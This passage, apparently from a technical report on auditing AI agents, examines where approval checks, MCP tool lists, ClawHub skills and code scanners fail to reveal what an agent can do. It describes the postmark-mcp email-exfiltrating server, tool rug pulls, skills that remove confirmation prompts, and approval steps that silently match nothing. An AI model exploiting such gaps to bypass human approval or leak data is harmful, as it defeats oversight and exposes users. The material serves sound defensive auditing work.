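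The approval setting in the shop's code lists both `resolve_complaint` and `issue_refund`, but the `issue_refund` entry matches nothing. As LangChain describes its approval feature, it compares the tool calls that the agent's model proposes with a list of tool names. The outer model never proposes `issue_refund`, because that tool belongs to the AutoGen agent. An inspector could easily conclude from the entry that refunds need approval, and nothing in the documentation suggests that the developer would get a warning.

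To require approval for each refund, the developer would have to use AutoGen's own settings or put a check inside the refund function.

### Logs and containers

LangChain's guide to combining AutoGen with LangGraph puts an AutoGen agent that runs code inside a single LangGraph node. AutoGen prints its conversation to the screen, but the node returns only the final message to the graph. In the guide's test run, the graph recorded only that message for a completed question.

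Software that records LangGraph runs may miss model calls made by another framework. According to ZenML's documentation, a recorder called Kitaru captures the model and tool calls that LangGraph exposes through callbacks (notifications that a program sends as it runs). Ordinary Python calls that send no notification get no separate entry. If an AutoGen agent inside a LangGraph node contacts its model directly, the record would probably contain only the node's input and output. An auditor would also need AutoGen's log and a way to match its entries to the outer call, such as a shared conversation number.

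The guide's AutoGen agent also runs generated code without a container. The code sets `use_docker` to `False` and `human_input_mode` to `NEVER`, and allows up to ten automatic replies. The first listing includes a comment that Docker is safer and should be turned on if available. LangChain's deployment version keeps `use_docker=False` but omits the comment. This setting is not part of LangGraph, so even a careful review of LangGraph would miss it.

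With other inner frameworks, the auditor may also have to check whether a sandbox setting still works. CrewAI's table of agent settings includes `code_execution_mode`, with the values "safe" and "unsafe". On another page, CrewAI marks the setting as deprecated, says it has removed its code interpreter tool, and directs developers to a separate sandbox service, so finding "safe" in an application's code would not establish where its code runs.

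### Controls that an added framework brings

An added framework can also make an agent easier to control. Wang and colleagues point to LangGraph's breakpoints, which pause a run so that a person can review it, and consider them well suited to financial risk management and medical diagnosis. LangChain's *How to use LangGraph Platform to deploy CrewAI, AutoGen, and other frameworks* lists other practical benefits, including saved state and a queue for busy periods. A developer with a working AutoGen agent could get these benefits without rewriting it.

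This reply is fair, so an auditor cannot simply treat each added framework as a further risk. How much control the developer gains depends on where the nodes begin and end. LangChain's deployment method puts the whole agent in a single node, and a breakpoint can stop a graph only before or after a node. In the shop, the employee could review the complaint before the AutoGen agents start or their answer after they finish, but could not intervene between two refunds.

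In its current documentation, LangChain recommends breakpoints for debugging and a function called `interrupt()` for human review. This function can pause a run at any point in a node, including inside a tool, but when the run resumes, LangGraph restarts the node from the beginning. If the developer placed `interrupt()` after the AutoGen conversation in the same node, the employee's answer would start that conversation again, and the agents could issue the same three refunds a second time.

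Placing `interrupt()` inside the refund function causes a different problem. `interrupt()` pauses the run by raising an exception, which Python uses to signal errors, and LangChain warns developers not to catch it. An inner framework that catches its tools' errors to report them to the model would also catch this exception. The refund would not go through, but nobody would receive the request for approval.

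A safer design would take `issue_refund` away from the AutoGen agents and have them return a list of proposed refunds with each order and amount. A separate LangGraph node would show the list to an employee through `interrupt()` and make the payments only after approval. LangChain advises rechecking outside data after a long pause, which matters here because a colleague may have refunded one of the orders by hand.

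## Tools supplied through MCP servers

An auditor can read the code for custom tools and added frameworks, either in the application or in a library it installs. But an application that uses an MCP server may contain only the server's address. The agent fetches the list of tools at runtime, and the code behind those tools may be on someone else's computer.

### How a server's tools reach the model

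*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes three roles in the protocol. The host is the application that contains the model, the client is the part of the host that handles the connection, and the server is the program that offers tools. A local server is a package that the host starts on its own machine, where it has the user's permissions and access to the user's files. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over the internet.

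In the current version of the protocol, using a server's tools takes four steps.

1. The developer gives the host a command that starts a local server, or the address of a remote one, along with a credential if the server needs it.
2. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
3. The server returns its list. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of the parameters), and it may have annotations, which are optional labels such as "read-only".
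4. The host shows these entries to the model with the agent's other tools. When the model requests one, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request, and the server runs its own code and returns the result.

An MCP client and server used to begin with a handshake. The version released in July 2026 removed this step, so each request is now self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

An MCP server supplies its list of tools at run time, which for an auditor is the important difference from other tools. The Model Context Protocol specification states that the set of tools "MAY change over time". The list may also depend on the client's credential, so an auditor who connects with a personal account could receive fewer tools than the agent does.

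Suppose the online shop connects its agent to a courier's remote MCP server. On the day of the review, the server's list has one tool, `track_parcel`. A month later the courier adds `redirect_parcel`, which sends a parcel to a new address. The framework and the shop's code still match the reviewed copies. But unless the developer has limited which tools the host accepts, the model will receive the new tool the next time the client fetches the list. A customer might then persuade the agent to redirect someone else's parcel.

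The shop may not learn of the change. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that servers supporting change notices send them, and only clients that have subscribed receive them. Its first version already included such a notice, so the design has allowed for changing tool lists from the start.

Since July, servers have also told clients how long they may treat a tool list as fresh. *Caching hints*, a Model Context Protocol page for Python developers, explains that the server only declares this period and clients may ignore it. To find out what the agent can do today, an auditor has to fetch the list with the agent's own credential.

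### What public servers offer

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected them from GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. A language model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each labelled 100 tools as a check, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

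Of the tools, 51% were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. When tools are weighted by downloads, however, the share for action rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%.

Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. A tool list is a poor guide to what an agent can do with these tools. An entry called `browser_click` shows that the agent can click, but what it can do by clicking depends on which websites it can reach and which accounts it is logged into.

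Stein uses downloads as a stand-in for use, though a downloaded server may never be called. The figures count installations of packages from two public registries, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to packages there. The counts exclude remote servers, which need no download, as well as cached and private copies. Stein cautions that the counts may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what they rely on in routine work.

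The calculation also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine action tools and three perception tools, each download adds nine action uses and three perception uses, even if the agent only ever reads. The 65% therefore describes the tools on the servers that people install, and the share of agents' actual calls that change anything could be much lower.

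This matters less for an audit than for a claim about usage, because the action space includes tools that the model never calls.

Servers are also becoming easier to write. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for labels that coding assistants leave, such as co-author credits, configuration files and changes from known bot accounts. The method misses unlabelled help, so the true share may be higher. Some of the rise could also come from assistants labelling their work more consistently. Stein is concerned that tools may multiply faster than people can oversee them.

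Stein's detailed example is financial transactions, which the institute tracked with the Bank of England. The number of servers with at least one payment tool rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the newer tools handle cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and less visible to regulators.

The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, from roughly 4,900. Payment servers therefore do not seem to have outgrown the rest, though the comparison is loose because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. For an auditor, the absolute number is probably more important. In early 2025, a developer who wanted an agent to make payments would often have had to write a function like the shop's `issue_refund`. A year later, the same developer could choose from more than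 1,500 public servers and might add only a line of configuration.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

Stein identified tools from developers' README files and server descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such descriptions are accurate by comparing them with the code of 2,214 Python servers. It looked for tools whose main function differs from the description and tools with undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data, sending information elsewhere or using far more computing resources than the description suggests.

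The program DCIChecker first finds each tool in the source code and extracts its name, description and parameters. It then collects the function the tool runs, the helper functions it calls up to three levels deep, and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. A language model compares this code with the tool's name, description and parameters.

The model gets two prompts because its answer depends on how the question is worded. The direct prompt asks whether the description and code are consistent, and the reverse prompt asks whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, a third prompt has the model weigh the reasons given for each.

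The method was validated on 400 tools that two of the researchers had checked by hand, with a third settling disagreements. The direct prompt alone found 47% of the mismatches. The reverse prompt found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full method found 97%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

The 97% detection rate is probably too high. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 sampled tools, but in the full dataset it flagged only about one in nine of the tools it could check. The researchers found five missed mismatches among the 200 sampled tools it had cleared, a rate of 2.5%. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 among the 15,123 tools it cleared in the full dataset. It correctly flagged about 1,830, so its detection rate would be nearer 83%. This estimate is rough because it rests on five errors, but it suggests that the rates below are somewhat low.

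| Unit counted | With a mismatch | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools extracted | 1,907 | 19,200 | 9.9% |
| Tools that DCIChecker could check | 1,907 | 17,030 | 11.2% |
| Servers with at least one mismatched tool | 775 | 2,214 | 35.0% |

The remaining 2,170 tools had no description. Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers do not realise that the Python software for building servers takes the description from a comment in the function. If they leave out the comment, the model sees only the tool's name and parameters.

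The per-server rate is higher because servers in this dataset have about nine tools on average, and one mismatch is enough for a server to be counted. If the mismatches had been spread at random over servers of equal size, about 60% of the servers would have had at least one. The actual share is 35% because mismatches cluster. 183 servers, each with three or more, account for 60% of all mismatched tools. An auditor who finds one inaccurate description on a server therefore has good reason to check the rest of that server's descriptions.

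Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the mismatched tools, or about 470 tools, which is 2.5% of all those extracted. One tool was supposed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was meant only to repeat a message but also returned a secret key.

The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description that included functions the code did not have. This usually makes an agent less capable than its tool list suggests, without enlarging its action space. It is more serious when the missing function is a safeguard. For example, one tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as requiring the user to approve each order first, but the code submitted orders directly. An auditor who relied on the description would have recorded an approval step that did not exist.

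Shi and colleagues allow that a tool's description may differ from its code without bad intent. A developer may update the code and forget the description, or describe a feature that is only planned.

Existing security scanners miss most mismatches between a tool's description and its behavior. Of the 197 confirmed mismatches in the hand-checked sample, Agent Scan raised an alert for 50 and MCP-Shield for 21, compared with 192 for DCIChecker. The comparison somewhat favors DCIChecker, because those 192 tools were included in the sample after DCIChecker flagged them. But the scanners look for other kinds of danger, so a clean result from one of them would be weak evidence that a tool does what its description claims.

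DCIChecker also needs the source code, which the operator of a remote server does not have to publish. Padilla warns that even where a public repository exists, the running server may be a different version or have different settings.

### Safety annotations in a random sample

MCP has four optional annotations that label a tool's risk in a standard way, which a host could use instead of relying on a free-text description. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. For example, a host could require approval for every tool marked as destructive.

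Many MCP servers do not provide tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the official registry, a public directory that listed 24,135 servers in August. All 400 were active servers that run locally from npm packages. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. Only 195 started, while 150 failed, 53 needed credentials, and two had unavailable packages.

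The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of these had no annotations. Afsar examined a small hand-picked set of well-known servers with the same program and found that 41.5% of their tools had none. A study of only well-known servers would therefore understate the share of tools in the registry that lack annotations.

Developers seem to annotate either every tool on a server or none. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 (63%) had none. This pattern makes the 58.8% per-tool rate of missing annotations less precise than it would be if the 2,766 tools had been annotated independently. One server had 300 tools, and if its developer had made the opposite choice about annotations, the per-tool rate would have moved by almost 11 percentage points.

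An annotation is also only another claim by the developer, and the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A false "read-only" label could lead a host to skip an approval request, whereas a missing annotation at least shows that the developer has not labelled the tool's risk. A cautious host could require approval for every tool without annotations, but that would include most of the tools in Afsar's sample.

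These results do not cover remote servers. Locally run npm servers made up 31% of the registry in August. Over the previous 39 days, servers available only remotely had grown from 43% to 50% of the registry, overtaking those available only as packages. Afsar notes that two snapshots cannot establish a trend.

### Changes after the review

In September 2025, postmark-mcp, a local MCP server that agents used to send email, began secretly copying its users' emails to an outside server. Its publisher was impersonating Postmark, an email delivery company that was not involved. According to Postmark, the impostor "built trust over 15 versions" and added the malicious code in version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, identifies the same version.

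Developers may have come to trust the package quickly. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. A developer could have correctly judged the package safe on September 16 and been running the malicious version the next day.

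Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads before npm removed the package. This is not a count of victims, because a download does not show which version someone used or whether they sent any email with it.

This kind of change does not require a new tool, description or parameter. The model can make the same call as before, and the email still arrives. Comparing the old and new tool lists would probably not have revealed the change.

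There is little evidence on how often servers change what their tools do. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured only changes to servers' entries in the official registry, using 120 snapshots taken between April 30 and July 28. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries changed in some way, which could be just a new version number, and 3.3% changed their description. This description is a summary of at most 100 characters for people browsing the registry, while the model reads separate descriptions of each tool.

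Bharti's two figures imply that about 72% of the servers whose entries changed within 30 days kept the same description. An auditor who checked only for changed descriptions would have missed most of these updates, including any like the postmark-mcp update.

Remote servers may not last long enough for a second review. Padilla confirmed 464 servers on the public internet in one scan in July 2026, and 41.6% of them had disappeared about three days later. Many were probably experiments or temporary deployments, and official servers run by a courier or bank presumably disappear far less often.

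### Pinning, signing, allow-lists and re-review

**Version pinning** means having the package manager install one exact version. It works well for local servers because the code that runs is still the code the auditor reviewed. The developer also has to pin the packages the server depends on, since any of those could change.

Developers who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 or earlier would have avoided the malicious version. Anyone who first installed 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept the malicious code, so the protection from pinning depends on how well the version was reviewed beforehand. Pinning may also be uncommon. Stein gives two installation commands as typical, and one of them installs the latest version of a browser server.

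A developer cannot pin the code that a remote server runs, because the client sends requests to an address and the server's operator decides what code handles them. The developer can choose a protocol version, but that only fixes the format of the messages. Pinning a local package that forwards calls to an online service has the same problem, because the service's code can still change.

**Signing** attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. It would not have stopped the publisher of postmark-mcp, who could have signed the malicious version too. It would have helped only developers who checked whether the signature belonged to Postmark.

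The MCP specification currently has no field in a tool definition for a version, hash (a short fingerprint computed from a text) or signature. If a courier signed its tool list, the shop could confirm who wrote the descriptions, but would still have no evidence of what the courier's code does.

**Allow-lists** name the servers or tools that an agent may use, and the host or a gateway (a program that sits between the agent and its servers) rejects everything else. They work equally well for local and remote servers. In the shop, an allow-list containing only `track_parcel` would keep `redirect_parcel` away from the model even if nobody noticed that the courier had added it. The July version of the protocol makes allow-lists easier to enforce for remote servers because it puts the tool's name in the header of each request, where a gateway can check it without reading the whole message.

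The allow-list has to identify the server as well as the tool. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, and the specification warns that a server's self-reported name may not be unique. An allow-list also cannot detect a change in what an approved tool does if its name stays the same. If the courier changed `track_parcel` so that it also updated the delivery address, the shop's list would still permit it. An allow-list would not have blocked postmark-mcp either, because developers who wanted it would have put it on the list themselves.

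**Reviewing tools again when the tool list changes** requires the client to keep a copy of the approved list. *MCP Rug Pull Attacks*, a blog post by the security company SecureW2, claims that most clients do not keep one, but gives no figures. *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You* (Totten, 2026) warns that a remote server's operator can rewrite a tool description at any time without triggering a new approval request.

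Some gateways make the comparison. According to MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine*, MCPProxy hashes each tool's name, description and parameters and compares the result with the approved hash. If the hash has changed, or the tool is new, the agent cannot call the tool until someone approves it. This would stop `redirect_parcel` without requiring access to the courier's code.

The documented hash does not include annotations. A server could therefore relabel a tool from destructive to read-only without changing its hash, and a host that relied on those labels might stop asking for approval. A fuller comparison would cover every field in the definition. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes keeping descriptions and parameters in a bill of materials, which a reviewer could compare with the current list.

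Auditors with many servers could miss most changes if they recheck only the servers that have changed often in the past. When Bharti tested this approach on the registry's summaries, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next, mostly because few servers had any history of such changes. Bharti recommends a new review whenever the hash changes, along with a regular check of the whole catalogue.

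The workload might be manageable for a single organisation. Bharti counted about two changed descriptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, an organisation with 20 servers would see one change about every 25 days. This is only a first guess, because live tool lists may change more often than the registry's summaries.

| Remedy | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Keeps the reviewed code if the developer also pins its dependencies. | Does not control the operator's code. |
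| Signing | Identifies the publisher and reveals later tampering. | Could authenticate a tool list, but not what the tools do. |
| Allow-list | Blocks tools that nobody has approved. | Works the same way. |
| Re-review of a changed list | Catches new tools and new wording. A new version number can also prompt a review of the code. | Catches new tools and new wording, but not a change in the code alone. |

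For a remote server, the useful options are an allow-list and a comparison of tool lists, but neither can detect a change like the one in postmark-mcp. The shop can limit the damage by giving the agent a credential that permits only tracking. If the courier enforces that limit, a request to redirect a parcel will fail even if the model has access to the redirect tool. The shop can also require approval for particular calls, but an employee approving `track_parcel` would see only its name and arguments, as with the custom tools.

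These measures cannot control what the courier does with the data it receives. If each tracking request includes a customer's name and address, the courier's server could start storing them or passing them on without changing its tool list, and the lookup would still look ordinary in the shop's log. The shop can avoid this by sending only the parcel number.

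## Skills installed from the ClawHub marketplace

A skill's written instructions can change what an agent does without adding anything to its tool list. An auditor can find new tools on an MCP server by fetching the server's tool list again, but the same check can miss a change made by a skill. The agent's user often installs the skill after the developer's review is over.

OpenClaw is a ready-made agent that runs on its user's own computer. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, notes that OpenClaw can run shell commands, handle files and make network requests, and that most users find and install skills on ClawHub, its public marketplace. Reviewing OpenClaw with only the tools and skills it ships with is equivalent to reviewing a base framework.

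That review can go out of date quickly, because installing a skill from ClawHub takes one command. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub had 18,412 skills on March 9, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 67,478 by May 31.

### New instructions for the same tools

The main file of a skill is called `SKILL.md`. The hypothetical one below files expense claims, and it is harmless.

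```markdown
---
name: expense-report
description: File an expense claim from a folder of receipts
---
When the user asks to file expenses:
1. Read every receipt in ~/Receipts/unfiled.
2. Note the date, supplier and total of each one.
3. Open the company's expenses page in the browser and fill in the form.
4. Attach the receipts, submit the claim and move the files to ~/Receipts/filed.
```

OpenClaw's *Skills* explains that the software puts each skill's name, description and location into the system prompt. The model loads a skill's full instructions if it judges that the skill would help with a task.

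The agent still has the same shell, file tools and browser, so comparing the old and new tool lists would not show that it now reads financial documents and submits claims to an employer.

The skill does not change the action space either. If the browser was already logged in to the expenses page, the agent could have submitted a claim without the skill, and the user could have typed the same four steps. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *Beyond Maliciousness* that a skill gains authority to direct the agent but no new privilege. But unlike a typed request, a skill's instructions stay installed, and the user may never have read them.

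Some skills do give the agent new access. If the expenses company offered an API, the user could enter a key for it in OpenClaw's settings, and OpenClaw would supply the key to the agent's process on each run. The agent could then use the key through its shell, and the tool list would still have no new entry.

A skill can also weaken human approval. Its author may list tools in the header of `SKILL.md`, and in at least one major agent this removes the confirmation prompts for those tools. Every other tool stays available, so an auditor would be wrong to read the list as a set of limits. The list is also often incomplete. Among 2,196 ClawHub listings with readable headers, Pandey and colleagues found 388 with such a list, and 88% of those lists left out something the skill appeared able to do.

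An auditor also has to find the right file. OpenClaw looks for skills in several places, and when two have the same name, it uses the one from the place with the highest priority. By default, ClawHub skills go into the workspace folder, which has the highest priority, so they can replace built-in skills of the same name. An auditor who read the built-in version would then be reviewing instructions the agent no longer follows.

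An organisation can restrict which skills an agent sees, but OpenClaw warns that this does not restrict the agent's use of the shell. If the organisation blocks the expense skill, the agent loses the instructions but can still submit a claim through the shell.

### Three scanners on the same skills

At the start of 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). By February 5, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

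ClawHub now screens the skills people publish. In its announcement of the VirusTotal partnership, OpenClaw says it blocks downloads of skills found to be malicious, leaves suspicious ones available with a warning, and rescans all active skills daily. It also tells users that "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

Koc and colleagues compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 public skills, using the latest version of each as of May 31. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, one of the scanners.

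| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, checked against about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services | 7.7% | Instructions that give the agent too much authority |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords | 6.6% | The skill's purpose, and whether the user would want it |
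| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 48.7% | Known malware, and code it does not see |

In total, 35,600 skills (52.8%) had a flag from at least one of the three scanners. Of these, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had flags from all three. Any two scanners agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement used in the AutoGen study, was between 0.045 and 0.082.

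These figures overstate the scanners' disagreement because SkillSpector flags far more skills than the others. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, the overlap between the two would have been at most 13.5%, and kappa at most 0.14. It actually flagged 79% of those skills. SkillSpector also accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills flagged by only one scanner.

Comparing VirusTotal with static analysis is a better test, since they flag similar numbers of skills. They both flagged only 586 skills, about 1.7 times as many as expected by chance.

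The scanners check for different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. For the expense skill, VirusTotal could correctly find no malware while SkillSpector correctly warned that the skill sends financial documents to a website. Koc and colleagues describe a real skill that uses an existing login to copy meeting notes to the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, while ClawScan, the marketplace's automated reviewer, rated it clean. The researchers consider both results correct, because the warning describes what the user accepts by installing the skill.

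ClawScan uses a language model to combine the scanners' results with information about the publisher. It rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. Of the 206 malicious skills, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%, but SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues take this as further evidence that VirusTotal specialises in finding malware in bundled code and SkillSpector in finding excessive authority.

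That explains why SkillSpector might miss malware, but not why it flagged malicious skills less often than clean ones (6.8% against 32.7%). It may have returned no usable result for many of the malicious skills. ClawScan's verdicts don't show which scanner is right either, because they depend partly on the scanners' results and no person has checked most of the verdicts.

Some disagreement among scanners probably comes from error. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five agreed on only 33. The researchers then checked whether a sample of skills that two scanners had both flagged fitted the software projects they came from. Only 15 of these 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project to compare them with.

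Flag rates also differ between studies of the same marketplace. In March, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills for which Holzbauer and colleagues had its results. In May, the comparable figure was 8.0%. ClawHub had grown, but growth alone would explain the fall only if VirusTotal had flagged just about 1.5% of the added skills. It seems more likely that VirusTotal changed how it scanned, or that the researchers differed in which of its results they counted.

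### How common vulnerable and malicious skills are

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary even more, mainly because researchers count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp, and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Its definition of a vulnerability covers deliberately malicious code, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that could enable harm, such as overly broad file access. The expense skill could count as vulnerable if it came with a script that used a package without specifying an exact version.

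In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked only for malicious skills. They counted a skill only if its code indicated intentional abuse and it showed at least one of six behaviours, such as stealing credentials or hiding functions from the user. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials, then manually reviewed the 762 that showed a warning sign. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The true share could be higher, because they did not run the other 94,093 skills. It could also change quickly, because one actor was responsible for more than half of the confirmed cases.

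Pandey and colleagues measured intent separately from exposure, their estimate of how much harm a skill's capabilities could do. They sampled 6,309 listings from July and August 2026, of which 2,362 came from ClawHub and the rest from skillsmp.

| Study | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | At least one vulnerability, broadly defined | 26.1% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | A high-severity pattern, which may suggest malicious intent | 5.2% |
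| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Malicious behaviour confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% |
| Pandey and colleagues | A malicious or suspicious verdict | 5.4% |
| Pandey and colleagues | High or critical exposure, whatever the intent | 25.7% |

The difference is large even within one marketplace. On skillsmp, running the skills confirmed 0.19% as malicious in January, while Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 6.6% of the skills they sampled there. They left out the most and least popular skills, and about a third of the threats across their whole sample were openly published hacking tools, which a security tester might install on purpose.

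The exposure figures are probably more useful to an auditor than the estimates of malice. Of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threat, so most of these skills probably match their descriptions, but they can still direct an agent to do consequential things. The scores come from a scanner that the researchers' own company, Metano Labs, builds and operates, and no outside party has evaluated it.

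### From a scan result to a particular agent

A ClawHub scan is a reasonable basis for rejecting skills that contain known malware and deciding which skills need a closer look. ClawHub also hosts the skills itself, so users do not depend on an outside project that may have changed since the scan. But a skill may download other software when it runs. Pandey and colleagues found that 99% of listings that declared dependencies had at least one without a fixed version.

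The scan cannot establish what a skill will do in a particular agent, because the scanners examine the skill without checking the agent's permissions. Two employees who install the same version of the expense skill get the same scan result. One may run OpenClaw in a container with a test account, while the other runs it on a laptop signed in to the company's payroll and email. A mistake by the first agent would do little harm, but the second could submit a false claim or attach the wrong documents.

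ClawHub's scan page *OpenClaw Docs* (2026) covers a skill that fetches OpenClaw's documentation. Static analysis found no suspicious patterns in the skill, though according to the page, ClawScan does not run it. The page also notes that the skill accepts any web address, so it could fetch pages from other sites. This may hardly matter on a home computer, but in an agent that can reach a company's internal websites, the same code could bring confidential pages into the conversation.

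Scanning skills one at a time also misses how they combine. Pandey and colleagues identified 397 listings with access to both credentials and the network, which could let secrets leave the computer, and they suggest that reviewers read such listings by hand. But one skill could instruct the agent to read credentials and another could instruct it to send data over the network, and neither skill's scan would show that the agent had both sets of instructions.

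An auditor therefore has to start with the computer the agent runs on, reading each installed skill and its scripts and checking what the agent's shell, browser and credentials would let those instructions do. OpenClaw can run an organisation's own check before it installs or updates any skill, and it stops the installation if the check doesn't return a valid decision. The check does not cover edits to an installed skill's files. By default, OpenClaw detects changes to a `SKILL.md` file and uses the new version from the agent's next turn, so the auditor also needs to compare the installed files with the approved copies.

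## Working out what an agent can do from all of its code

An auditor who reads an agent's tools, servers and skills one at a time can miss actions that depend on several of them. In 2026, researchers published several programs that follow data through an agent's whole source code, including its custom tools. Cihon and colleagues, by contrast, had people search for a few settings.

The technique is called taint tracking. The program marks untrusted or secret data where it enters (the source) and follows it to any place where it could do harm (the sink). In the shell example, the source is the `command` parameter, which the model fills in, and the sink is the line that passes it to the operating system. A sanitiser is code between the two that makes the data safe, for instance by rejecting any command not on a short list. The program reports a finding if data can get from source to sink without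 passing through a sanitiser.

### Agent Audit and unrecognised tools

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for agents written in Python. The scanner performs taint tracking in four stages and also checks configuration files for exposed passwords and MCP servers with overly broad access.

1. It marks the sources, which include function parameters, data from web requests and the output of some LangChain calls.
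2. It builds a graph of how values move through the code.
3. It looks for sanitisers. If it finds one, it multiplies its confidence in the finding by 0.20.
4. It searches the graph for a route to a sink, such as a shell command, a database query or `eval()`, which runs text as Python code.

Agent Audit gives a finding a starting confidence of 0.90 if it is inside a function recognised as a tool, and 0.55 if it is inside any other function. Tools start higher because the model may supply their inputs. Agent Audit recognises tools by 12 patterns, including LangChain's `@tool` decorator, a marker that a developer writes above a function. After further rules adjust the confidence, Agent Audit labels the finding "block" if the score is at least 0.92, "warn" if it is at least 0.60 and "info" if it is at least 0.30, and suppresses anything lower.

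If Agent Audit does not recognise how a developer registers a custom tool, the same flaw therefore starts in the "info" tier instead of the "warn" tier. The shell example passes `run_command` to AutoGen's `register_function` instead of using a decorator. Zhang, Nian and Zhao name LangChain and CrewAI among the supported frameworks but not AutoGen, so the shell tool would probably start at 0.55. The output would still include the finding, but a team that acts only on warnings would ignore it.

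Recognised tools can have a similar problem, because Agent Audit tracks data only within a single function. Suppose a developer shortens a long tool function, as is ordinary good practice, by moving the shell line into a helper function. The sink is then in the helper, whose parameter counts as a source. But the helper is not a tool, so the finding would again start at 0.55.

Agent Audit's treatment of sanitisers is riskier because it counts `isinstance()`, which checks a value's type, as one. If a developer added a check that `command` is text, the starting confidence would fall from 0.90 to 0.18, low enough for Agent Audit to suppress the finding. The check would not make the tool safer, since every shell command is text.

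On a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. The general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11 respectively, partly because they do not analyse MCP configurations, which contain 10 of the 42 vulnerabilities. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built both the benchmark and Agent Audit. Because the samples are small, the results are a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect in a large project.

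### The scan of six open-source projects

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports Agent Audit's results on six well-known projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. Tool misuse, in which a tool accepts input from the model without validating it, made up 64% of all findings.

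These findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities. Only 134 were in the highest confidence tier, so at least 135 of the critical findings were not. A critical rating describes how serious a flaw would be if it were real. Some findings may also describe intended behavior. SWE-agent and CodeAct are designed to let a model run commands or code, so a report that the model's text reaches a shell could be correct without revealing a mistake. The danger depends largely on where the commands run.

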